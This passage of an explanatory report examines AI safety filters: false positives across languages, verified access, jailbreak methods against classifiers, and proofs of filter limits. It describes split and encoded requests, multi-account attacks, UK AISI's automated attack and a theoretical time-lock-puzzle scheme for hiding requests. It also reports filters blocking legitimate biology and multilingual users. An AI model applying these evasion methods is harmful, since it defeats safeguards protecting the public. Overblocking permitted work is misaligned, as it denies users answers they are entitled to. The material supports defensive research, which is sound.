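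Anthropic explains the change with what it calls a safety margin. Biology requests can be placed on a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with dual-use research in between. Classifiers make errors near any boundary, so Anthropic put its boundary before the start of dual-use research, among requests that are very probably harmless. The safety margin is the band between that boundary and the start of dual-use research. It catches some dangerous requests that the classifier scores too low, but it also blocks ordinary questions. The margin was very wide at launch, and Anthropic narrowed it in August.

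A provider can narrow the margin by raising the threshold, but the classifier will then miss more harmful requests. Anthropic says its retrained classifier does better than this because it distinguishes harmless from dual-use questions more accurately. That is plausible, since new rules and examples can improve how the classifier ranks requests. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't include detection rates from before and after the retraining. Anthropic says only that it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests.

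The 85% reduction also covers fallbacks of every kind. If there were 100 before the update, 15 remain, and some of those are blocks that Anthropic intends. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks in Fable 5, and Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. When the filter blocks a virologist's legitimate question, the virologist loses the answer, but the block won't appear in any false positive rate because the filter applied the policy correctly.

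### Errors by language and dialect

Astroware tried to stop HaloGuard 1.0 from treating a foreign language as a sign of harm, but succeeded only in part. In the company's own multilingual test, the smaller version of the model wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts in English, 68.5% in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. The larger version, with 4 billion weights, did somewhat better but still flagged 60.7% of the Indic prompts and 52.6% of the Southeast Asian ones.

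On this test, the false positive rate for Chinese, Japanese and Korean is 22.5%, almost the same as for English, while the rates for the Indic and Southeast Asian groups are unusually high. *HaloGuard 1.0* instead compares these results with an English rate of 4.3%, which comes from other test sets and makes the rate for Chinese, Japanese and Korean look high too.

Astroware attributes the errors to these two groups having the smallest shares of harmful examples in the training data. Its own breakdown contradicts this, and the cause is still unclear. Harmful examples make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data and 26.7% of the European and Semitic data, where the model made far fewer errors.

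Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages. They used HateCheck and its multilingual version, two public collections of short test sentences that native speakers wrote or checked. The harmless sentences are designed to resemble hate. Some quote a hateful remark to object to it, and others swear without attacking anyone. The hateful sentences in this comparison contain no slurs or swearing. The table shows results for three of the systems in four of the languages. Each cell gives the share of harmless sentences flagged, then the share of hateful sentences missed.

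| Language | Keyword list | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion weights | PolyGuard, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% / 60.7% | 26.2% / 8.6% | 60.7% / 0.7% |
| German | 30.6% / 83.4% | 31.0% / 15.9% | 65.4% / 5.5% |
| Arabic | 4.3% / 100% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 69.0% / 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0% / 100% | 19.9% / 77.1% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

The keyword list never flags Hindi speakers because its Hindi entries are in a different script from their messages, so it gives them no protection either. Judged only by false positives, the list would seem to work best for Hindi speakers. Qwen3Guard has the same problem to a lesser degree.

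For the two larger guard models, the differences in over-flagging between languages are no bigger than chance would produce. Qwen3Guard's best and worst languages are 11.2 points apart, and Sabadin and colleagues calculate that a test of this size would show a gap of about 11.6 points even if the model treated every language equally. The real differences between languages are in how much hate these models miss. Rankings of languages can mislead when the tests are small. If a filter had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 sentences per language would still show a gap of 9.2 points, on average, between the best and worst.

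Developers built these guard models to judge requests to a chatbot, so hate speech is outside their intended task. The sentences are also much harder to judge than ordinary traffic. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, which sells detection of harmful behaviour and would benefit from the argument that current filters rely too much on wording. They did not test Tuteliq's products.

Both of these studies used different sentences in different languages. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) isolates the effect of language. It tests guards that check each action an AI agent is about to take, which are similar to content filters. Only the user's instruction was translated, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, while the agent's 1,220 recorded steps stayed the same. If a verdict changes by more than it does between repeated runs,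 the language is responsible.

Some mid-sized open guards blocked more harmless steps after the instruction was translated. The largest increase was 5.0 percentage points, for Nvidia's 30-billion-weight Nemotron 3.5 in Amharic. Several guards with fewer than 10 billion weights missed more attacks instead, and one specialised guard, ShieldAgent, made fewer false alarms in every language. The strongest commercial models changed by at most about one point. Rewording the instruction in English generally had less effect than translating it. The averages can still hide large failures. Translating one instruction into Turkish raised the share of steps that one guard blocked under it from 12% to 92%.

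Sabadin and colleagues review work from 2019 in which classifiers labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. The classifiers were toxicity scorers that predate the current guard models. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the training data, who called fewer of these tweets offensive once the researchers told them the likely dialect.

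*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the problem persists, though it examined reward models rather than filters. Reward models score a language model's replies during training, and those tested agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on texts in African American Language than on texts in White Mainstream English.

*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) reports that three models behind a Bangla filter refused 73.3% of permitted prompts in dialect or colloquial language. The test had only 354 prompts, about 150 of them permitted, spread over several forms of the language. The exact percentage is therefore unreliable, but an effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

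### Who pays for a cautious filter

Anthropic defends its broad biology filter by saying that the alternative was to delay Fable 5. Better classifiers would have taken weeks or months more, and everyone would have had to wait, including the great majority who never ask about biology. A user whose question is wrongly blocked loses some time and gets a weaker answer, while a dangerous question that the filter misses could, in the worst case, contribute to a catastrophe. If the harm is large enough, it is reasonable to block thousands of harmless questions for each dangerous one caught.

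For researchers, the block covers their whole subject, and people also die when drugs and vaccines are delayed. Security defenders have a similar complaint. They often have to build an attack to find out whether a weakness is real, and Anthropic tells them to expect high fallback rates on Fable 5, even though it can help with routine security work. Defenders who follow the rules are left with the older Opus 4.8, while criminals can use other models, including open ones with no filter.

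Anthropic's comparison is stronger than it may look to a frustrated biologist, who would not have had Fable 5 under the alternative either. The more important issue is how long the restriction lasts. Once a model is on sale, the provider earns money from everyone else and is under less pressure to make the model usable for the people it has shut out. In autumn 2026, four months after the launch, Anthropic still advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology.

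The case for the filter also depends on how much less dangerous the fallback model is. If Opus 5 could give an attacker nearly the same help, the filter would hinder researchers for little gain in safety. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5.

Mistaken blocks also cause smaller problems for users. After a fallback in Claude's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the old message can then trigger the filter again. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that the filter blocked before any reply. By autumn it was charging for some categories of refusal, including those from its biology filter, and it said it chose these categories because their false positive rates were low. A student whose harmless question triggers the biology filter therefore pays for the blocked request and, if fallback is on, for the second model's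 answer.

### Verified access

Providers mainly respond to mistaken blocks by checking the person as well as the text. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets life-science professionals use its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. Its Cyber Verification Program similarly loosens safeguards on Opus for defensive security work. OpenAI has comparable arrangements for vetted researchers.

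Vetting users addresses a problem that better classifiers cannot solve, since a vaccine developer and an attacker can send identical requests. Knowing an account holder's employer and past work may help tell them apart. If vetting works, harmful requests are also rarer among approved users than among the public, so the provider can relax the filter's threshold for them with less risk than relaxing it for everyone.

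Vetting can also reject legitimate users and fail to prevent misuse. A university laboratory can document its work more easily than an independent security researcher, a student or a small company in a country where the provider has few contacts. An approved employee can misuse access, and a thief can steal an approved account. Anthropic also warns of states with active weapons programmes, which can set up a convincing research institute more easily than most.

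The programmes also have gaps. Neither of Anthropic's lists includes Fable 5, for which the company was still only planning to open dual-use work in biology and cyberdefence. And verification doesn't help people with no profession to verify, such as a patient who asks about a medicine's toxicity or a Hindi speaker whose ordinary question a filter scores too high.

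## How do filters fail against people who try to get past them?

Providers accept mistaken blocks to stop the few people who mean harm, but those people can change their approach after every refusal. Testers who do the same have eventually got past most of the systems they attacked. The important measures of a filter are therefore how much work a successful attack takes and how useful the resulting answers are.

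### Where the gaps are

An attacker can split a prohibited request into harmless-looking parts and rely on the main model to put them together. A classifier that checks only the prompt may then score every part as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues found this weakness in Anthropic's 2025 design and addressed it with the exchange classifier, which can still catch the request once the model begins to answer, because the model often restores the hidden request at that point. The restored text tends to resemble a cipher, and Anthropic's classifiers had already learned to block ciphers.

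The exchange classifier is also the defence against disguised wording in the reply, such as coded or figurative language. Having the prompt makes it harder to fool, but it still has to interpret the wording correctly, and it is usually a much smaller model than the one it guards.

That difference in ability also matters for languages and formats the filter handles badly. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests companies' models and safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack because it can converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't follow. Qwen3Guard's poor results on Hindi in Latin script suggest how large this gap can be.

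Developers can train the filter on more languages and formats. They can also block whatever it can't interpret, but this would mistakenly block more requests from people who are already blocked too often. A probe might also help, since it uses the activations of the main model, which does handle the language. This is a guess, because Cunningham and colleagues don't report results by language.

An attacker can also spread the work over several conversations or accounts, so that each request is permissible on its own. A filter that scores one conversation at a time has no reason to block any of them. OpenAI includes this case in its threat model for GPT-6 Astra and assesses cyber risk for whole operations and campaigns. Developers can defend against this by linking conversations, but to do so they must store the text and be able to tell when several accounts belong to the same person. Anthropic's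 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) defends the 30-day storage rule, which the company later dropped, as a way to study and counter jailbreaks.

Attackers can automate the search for a prompt that gets through, using software that tries huge numbers of variations and receives only the filter's decision to block or allow each one. Each decision gives the attacker a little information, and a filter that checks each request separately can't detect that it follows thousands of similar ones. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported what the institute believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. By UK AISI's count, more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming had previously produced only one fully successful attack on them.

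The software sent about 660,000 queries, which cost roughly $330. UK AISI then tested the result on biological-misuse questions that the search had not used, and scored the answers for specific technical details. The average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% when the team added basic prompting techniques. The average score was 75.6% against the classifier that checks prompts for OpenAI's GPT-5, after about 800,000 queries and $210.

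The low price understates how hard the attack is. The method took UK AISI months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The companies had also exempted the testers' accounts from penalties such as bans. If a provider closed each account after 100 blocked requests, and the filter blocked half of the 660,000 requests, the attacker would use up 3,300 accounts. UK AISI recommends this type of defence, which monitors for suspicious patterns across many requests, and doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added defences against the attack, but UK AISI's announcement doesn't include test results for them.

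### Anthropic's bounty programme

Anthropic compared its designs by paying outsiders to attack them. Each participant got access to a protected model and had to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight target questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rewards rose with the number of questions answered, with a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign.

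Language models graded the answers using a rubric for each question, which listed the key points a detailed answer would contain. Anthropic generated each rubric from answers given by a model without safeguards. A participant's answer counted as harmful if it included at least half as many of these points as the unprotected model's. If the unprotected model covered 20 points, for example, an answer needed at least 10 to count. The rubric separates answers with real content from those that merely sound cooperative, but a detailed answer can still be wrong.

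Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five of the eight questions. They divide the number of such attacks by the number of queries, because participants tested some systems far more than others. They exclude participants if the classifiers refused 5% or less of their queries, since these people might have been using the free access for something else.

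| Anthropic's system | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | Rough 95% interval for the rate | Attacks in the programme that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 | 1 |
| Cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 | 0 |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 | 0 |

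The last system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming without what Cunningham and colleagues call a universal jailbreak. Their definition of "universal" is stricter than the usual one, which is success on most of the questions in a domain. The one high-risk vulnerability in the last system worked on at least six of the eight test questions, so it arguably meets the usual definition. Nobody in the programme got all eight answers at half the unprotected model's level of detail.

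The bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results therefore understate what a skilled and well-equipped attacker can do. There is no similar footnote about the last system, but the cascade shows that a clean result from one group of testers is weak evidence of what another group would find. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* also describes testers from the American and British governments finding a range of vulnerabilities in the company's classifiers, some after deployment.

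### Is 2 in 226,000 better than 13 in 695,000?

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the earlier system's, but both counts are small, and a few more or fewer discoveries by chance would have changed them a good deal.

For rare events that occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. A count of 13 is compatible with a long-run average of 6.9 to 22.2 for the same number of queries. If the average were below 6.9, the chance of counting 13 or more would be less than 2.5%, and if it were above 22.2, the chance of counting 13 or fewer would be less than 2.5%. Dividing by 0.695 million queries gives a 95% interval of about 10 to 32 vulnerabilities per million. A count of 2 in 0.226 million queries is compatible with an average of 0.24 to 7.2, or about 1 to 32 per million.

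The second interval covers nearly all of the first. Two systems can differ even if their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is useful. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the 921,000 queries sent to the two systems. If both were equally strong, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up in the exchange classifier, and 2 or fewer would have turned up there about a quarter of the time. By the same calculation, the exchange classifier's true rate could be anywhere from a twentieth of the earlier system's rate to about twice that rate. The figures are consistent with a real improvement but don't establish one.

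Combining the three newer systems, which all judge the reply in the context of the prompt, strengthens the case that the newer designs are harder to attack. Together they had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no harder to attack than the earlier system, a result at least this favourable would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is decent evidence, but it can't separate the effects of the exchange classifier, the newer underlying models and the probe.

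The calculation also treats each vulnerability as an independent discovery, but one participant may find several related attacks, which makes the real uncertainty larger. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old ones with their rubrics to practise on, and moved more of the reward to attacks that worked on many questions. Practice material should make vulnerabilities easier to find, but lower rewards for narrower attacks may have discouraged some reports. The protected model changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the earlier system to Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

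Attack time is another measure, though it relies on participants' own reports. The four attacks that got the earlier system to answer every question took 27 hours on average. The only one that did so on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took 33 hours on average, and the one in the final system took 30. With so few attacks, these times don't show a clear trend.

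A rate per million queries helps compare designs, but it doesn't measure the risk that a determined attacker will succeed. UK AISI's automated search alone sent more than three times as many queries as all the participants who tested the final system combined. Once someone finds a jailbreak, others can copy it without repeating the search, so it also matters how quickly the company finds and closes the gap. OpenAI says it will use a round-the-clock response programme to investigate new findings.

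### What evasion costs the attacker

Getting past a filter can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply.

Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Without an attack, the model scored 49 percentage points above that. With one attack it scored 7 points above, losing about 85% of its advantage over guessing, and with the other it scored 24 points above, losing about half. The model probably does worse because it has to decode the request and write in an awkward format while it works on the problem.

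This loss gives some protection, because making a weapon involves many steps and an attacker with little training may not notice which steps in an answer are wrong. But the two attacks reduced the model's ability by very different amounts, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that attackers can probably find others that preserve more of it. UK AISI's experience supports this conclusion. The universal jailbreaks it has found reliably extract prohibited information with an accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

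The protection also shrinks as models improve, because a stronger model can lose some of its ability and still match an older model that has lost none. Multiple-choice accuracy is also an indirect measure of how well a model can guide somebody through laboratory work. An attacker who needs only one missing fact can ask for it repeatedly and compare the answers.

Companies can take this loss of ability into account when they decide which jailbreaks are serious. For Astra, OpenAI had four private red-teaming organisations look for jailbreaks that opened up prohibited behaviour while leaving the model able to do the task. The testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, which ordinary users can't. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The result is encouraging for the complete system, but the criteria exclude jailbreaks that worked but weakened the model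 too much.

### The main model without its filter

The automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers also had to get past the main model's refusal training. UK AISI used a basic jailbreak that a person had found, and describes such jailbreaks as much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers.

OpenAI's figures suggest that refusal training has since improved. In its cybersecurity jailbreak tests without filters, the refusal rate was 91.5% for Astra (95% interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9% to 64.1%). The intervals are far apart, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

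A bigger concern is that the prompts targeted earlier models. The biology results show how strongly this affects Sol's score. Sol refused only 5.8% of the "high risk" biology prompts, while Astra refused 97.3%. Yet on OpenAI's separate test of severe biological requests, Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time. The low score therefore measures how Sol handles prompts written to beat models like it, and is weak evidence about ordinary misuse.

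Astra could have its own advantage if its training had prepared it for the attackers used in the tests. To check for this, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each test from an attacker model that it hadn't used to generate training data. This makes the improvement more credible, although a future attacker will be able to study Astra itself.

Even a high refusal rate offers limited protection against repeated attempts. If every prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker with ten different prompts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one version of an attack will often resist the next. OpenAI therefore also tests with attackers that respond to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any permitted attempt. Astra did better than its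 predecessors on this test too.

OpenAI also ran automated red-teaming against Astra with its filters in place. One part of this testing used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, not counting the computing power used by the attacking models. The attackers could see the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies. They found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing software exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations before continuing the tests. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

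Some prohibited requests get through without a jailbreak. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on. This version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. The 17.1% it didn't refuse isn't a count of serious failures, because SecureBio and OpenAI may disagree about which requests should be refused, and answers that aren't refusals vary in how dangerous they are.

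### From ten minutes to seven hours

By December 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the effort needed to break the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes and used a publicly known weakness. On the later one, this took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

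The comparison covers two systems and one of the best-defended subjects, so it doesn't show that safeguards in general became 40 times stronger. The institute measured whether the model complied, not whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could have used it. It expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

Other results from the same period show uneven progress. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's work, Davies (2025) reported that getting past safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also reported differences between recent models from different providers, with some taking about 30 minutes and others five hours. A buyer who knows only that a company's biology safeguards are strong can't infer much about its safeguards against fraud, or about a competitor's model.

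UK AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much work companies put into their safeguards. In results from a public attack competition, differences in models' capability, measured by GPQA score, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097). A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be safer against misuse.

Tests of Claude Fable 5 had mixed results. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, and that outside organisations didn't find one either. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported that UK AISI jailbroke the launch version within a few hours for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, UK AISI had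 extended the attack to harmful sequences of actions with software tools, but it hadn't completed any long malicious task.

Both accounts can be true. In its statement, Anthropic reserves "universal" for a method that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, and UK AISI's attack may have been narrower than that. There is still no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, as Anthropic acknowledges in proposing its own scale. Comparing "a few hours" for Fable 5 with the seven hours in the *Trends Report* also doesn't show that safeguards had become weaker. UK AISI had a short testing window and had to adapt its methods to long tasks that used tools, and it warned that the time taken doesn't measure the relative strength of Fable 5's safeguards.

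Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently build a system that resists every jailbreak. Its stated aim for Fable 5 was to make narrow jailbreaks the only easy ones, make universal ones very expensive, and detect successful attacks quickly enough to shut them down. This aim is reasonable if the main danger comes from people with little time or skill. It offers less protection against a state or a well-funded group, which can pay for weeks of expert work and many accounts.

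UK AISI also argues for strong safeguards on the most capable models. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls over time, so other developers will eventually offer the same ability, perhaps with weaker protection. Safeguards on the first models to reach it can delay widespread misuse, giving defenders time to fix vulnerable software or prepare public-health measures. The delay is much shorter if a comparable open-weight model appears soon afterwards. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

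## Could any separate filter catch everything?

Testers have got past most of the filters they attacked, but a better filter might have stopped them. Two groups of computer scientists have tried to settle the question with proofs. One argument depends on filters being much faster than the models they guard. The other depends on harmless-looking text having a second meaning for its recipient, or becoming harmful when the recipient combines it with other texts.

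### Hiding a request in an ordinary prompt

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) made the argument about speed in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. The group, which includes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, later published a revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). They consider a provider that puts a filter in front of a powerful model it doesn't trust. The filter is much faster than the model and has no access to its weights. It must also let ordinary prompts through, so it can't block everything.

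The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow for anyone else to solve. In the standard version, the maker multiplies two prime numbers to get n and picks a starting number. The solver has to square that number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n.

In a small example, n is 77 (7 × 11), the starting number is 2 and there are ten squarings. The results, modulo 77, are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. The maker can take a shortcut because they know the two primes. Ten squarings amount to raising 2 to the power 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, and 2⁴ is 16. With very large primes, cryptographers believe that nobody else has a shortcut. Extra processors don't help either, because each squaring needs the result of the one before, as Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in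 *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT.

Ball and colleagues assume that such puzzles exist, and also one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved either assumption, though cryptographers rely on similar ones all the time. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Software that generates ordinary prompts makes random choices. A letter might open with "Hello" or "Hi" and end with "Thanks" or "Many thanks". If the first option in each pair stands for 0 and the second for 1, the letter records two binary digits.
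2. The attacker encrypts a prohibited request, using the solution of a time-lock puzzle as the key. Until someone solves the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits.
3. The attacker generates an ordinary prompt, but uses these digits in place of the random choices. The result reads like any other prompt.
4. The model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If it finds no hidden request, it responds normally.
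5. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell this prompt from an innocent one. If it blocks such prompts, it must block innocent ones at almost the same rate.

The theorem requires a wide gap in speed between the model and the filter. If the model can take t steps in sequence for each token, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than about t^ε steps, where ε is some constant between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and t were a million, the filter would have fewer than 1,000 steps. A filter with a twentieth of the model's steps would have 50,000, so the theorem wouldn't cover it. The puzzle may well defeat that filter too, since solving it should take nearly all t steps. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion weights, is far smaller than the leading models. That makes some gap realistic, but the difference in size doesn't establish that the gap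 is as wide as the theorem requires.

The result for filters on replies is stronger in one respect, because it holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. The filter receives both the prompt and the reply. Ball and colleagues show how to turn any well-behaved model into one whose replies the filter can't distinguish from the original model's, but which do harm later. Each harmful reply hides a puzzle that takes far longer to solve than the time the filter has, and the harm appears only when someone or something in the outside world solves it.

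Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) restate this theorem in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* and note that its proof constructs a new measure of harm as well as a new model. The proof therefore shows that some conceivable harm would escape the filter, but not that a weapons recipe in plain English would. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They are concerned with harder cases, such as a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of client.

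A filter could also rewrite every prompt before passing it on, which might scramble a message hidden in the choice of words. This also fails if the attacker can hide the message in a watermark (a statistical pattern in the text) that survives the rewriting.

### Does the proof apply to real models?

For every honest model, the proof by Ball and colleagues constructs a modified version that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. Any user can trigger this behaviour without sharing a secret with the model, but somebody must have built it in, and no company is known to sell such a model. Marinov and Fitzgerald say that the theorem doesn't show that an arbitrary deployed model can be jailbroken.

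Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concluded more broadly that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. This is reasonable if one filter has to work on every possible model, as it would if a regulator imposed it on models nobody could inspect, but a company that filters its own honestly trained model has an easier task.

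Ball and colleagues concede that their model may seem contrived, but answer that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum in which thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw that had looked like a theoretical edge case. Researchers who followed up on the work found that several commercial models would decode disguised requests and answer them. This gives the argument some support, but it is uncertain evidence about separate filters. Quanta Magazine describes the result as getting past the models' filters, while Ball and colleagues attribute it to the protections inside the models.

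The paper's own experiment tests separate filters, though small ones. Llama Guard 2, with 8 billion weights, let through 34% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, and between 66% and 88% when simple encodings disguised them. ShieldGemma, with 2 billion, let through 79% undisguised and 78% to 92% disguised. Llama Guard 2 missed more prompts when they were disguised, which fits the theory. ShieldGemma missed most of them even without a disguise, which has little to do with time-lock puzzles. A prompt that gets past a filter also doesn't necessarily get a useful answer.

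### One digit at a time

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) had already argued that some failures have nothing to do with speed. It starts from Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science. If a policy prohibits programs for what they do when run, no algorithm can sort every program correctly.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) states that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy prohibits it. An algorithm can do this for a ban on listed phrases but not for a ban on false statements of arithmetic. Real models, however, have a maximum reply length, so the number of possible replies is finite. A perfect filter then exists in principle, although there may be no practical way to build it. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that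 Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited.

They therefore add an argument that works for short texts. Suppose a model has a secret number, 7294, that it must never reveal. A user asks it to add 3 to each digit and keep only the last digit of each result. The model replies "0527", and the user reverses the rule to recover the secret. The filter can add 0527 to its list of prohibited replies, but a different rule could turn the secret into 1638 or any other four-digit number. To block every reply that a user might decode into the secret, the filter would have to block all four-digit numbers.

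Glukhov and colleagues prove that a filter must permit every text or none if it has to meet a very strict requirement, that a text counts as prohibited whenever its recipient can decode it into something prohibited. If a filter permits some texts and prohibits others, there is a rule that turns some of the prohibited texts into permitted ones, and a user might have the reverse rule to recover the originals. The proof also assumes a model that can apply any rule it is given without mistakes, which the models of 2023 could not do reliably.

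The other argument is that permitted pieces can add up to a prohibited whole. The user opens four separate conversations, asks for one digit of the secret in each, and gets 7, 2, 9 and 4. No filter can ban single digits and leave the model useful. Even if the filter permits only the replies "yes" and "no", 14 questions are enough to find any number from 0 to 9999.

The number of questions grows with the length of the secret. At eight yes-or-no answers per character, a text of 3,000 characters takes 24,000 questions. Asking for larger pieces takes fewer questions, but the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. A list of the digits from 0 to 9 contains every digit of the secret number but doesn't help a user who doesn't know the order. Glukhov and colleagues accept this limit and say the practical risk has to be judged case by case.

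### Giving the filter more to work with

Some newer filters, such as probes, differ from the ones in these proofs because they read the main model's activations. The model that Ball and colleagues construct has to recover the hidden request before answering it, so traces of the request should appear in its activations, where a probe can read them without solving the puzzle. This removes the filter's main disadvantage, but a probe trained on ordinary requests might not detect the recovered one. Glukhov and colleagues left such methods out of their analysis and doubted that anyone could easily guarantee their reliability.

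An exchange classifier, which checks the reply together with the prompt, weakens both arguments. In the theorem on prompts, the model answers the hidden request as openly as it would a direct one, so the classifier can examine a plain prohibited answer. In the example of the secret number, the prompt also gives the classifier the rule for changing the digits. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their "everything or nothing" result doesn't cover filters that combine information from the prompt and the reply. Their argument about permitted pieces still applies, and it is still difficult to predict what a program in the prompt will do.

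Giving the filter more computing power takes it outside the theorem on prompts, but the theorem on replies still applies until the filter is as powerful as whoever eventually uses the reply. Ball and colleagues conclude that effective filtering needs resources comparable to the model's, along with access to its weights. They prove only that a filter with far fewer resources can't work for every model. Whether comparable resources would be enough remains open, and an equally powerful filter would raise the question of who checks it. Extra power doesn't help against requests split into pieces, because the filter still lacks the information it needs.

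*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) built on the work of Ball and colleagues and tested several filters with increasing amounts of computation. The rate of harmful replies fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. The study used fairly simple filters and identified harmful replies by keyword. Even the "white-box-inspired" filter used features such as reply length instead of activations. The plateau in harmful replies may result from these choices, so it is weak evidence about the best commercial filters.

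Monitoring an account over time helps mainly against requests split into pieces. Four questions about the digits of one number look suspicious together, and Glukhov and colleagues recommend monitoring users and controlling access. An attacker can respond by using several accounts or by getting each piece from a different company, so that no provider sees them all. The pieces also have legitimate uses, so a monitor that reacts to every possible combination will block more innocent people. An account's history may not help detect a request hidden in a single prompt.

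### Worst cases and ordinary costs

These proofs establish that failures exist, but not how hard they are to find or how many attackers will find them. Amer and colleagues show that a filter can have a low average error rate even when the policy it enforces is undecidable. Given a list of common texts that covers 99.9% of what a model produces, a filter could pass the permitted texts on the list and block everything else. Nobody would build such a filter, but it would never let a prohibited text through and would wrongly block at most 0.1% of replies.

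For people who defend filters as one layer among several, a filter only has to make attacks take more effort than most attackers can manage. By that standard, the rise from ten minutes to seven hours in UK AISI's tests is progress. Filters are also cheap, and a company can update one without retraining the model. Glukhov and colleagues agree that trained detectors make attacks harder.

The weakness of this defence is that the first attacker may pay most of the cost for everyone else. Amer and colleagues give a lower limit on the damage that helps to show why:

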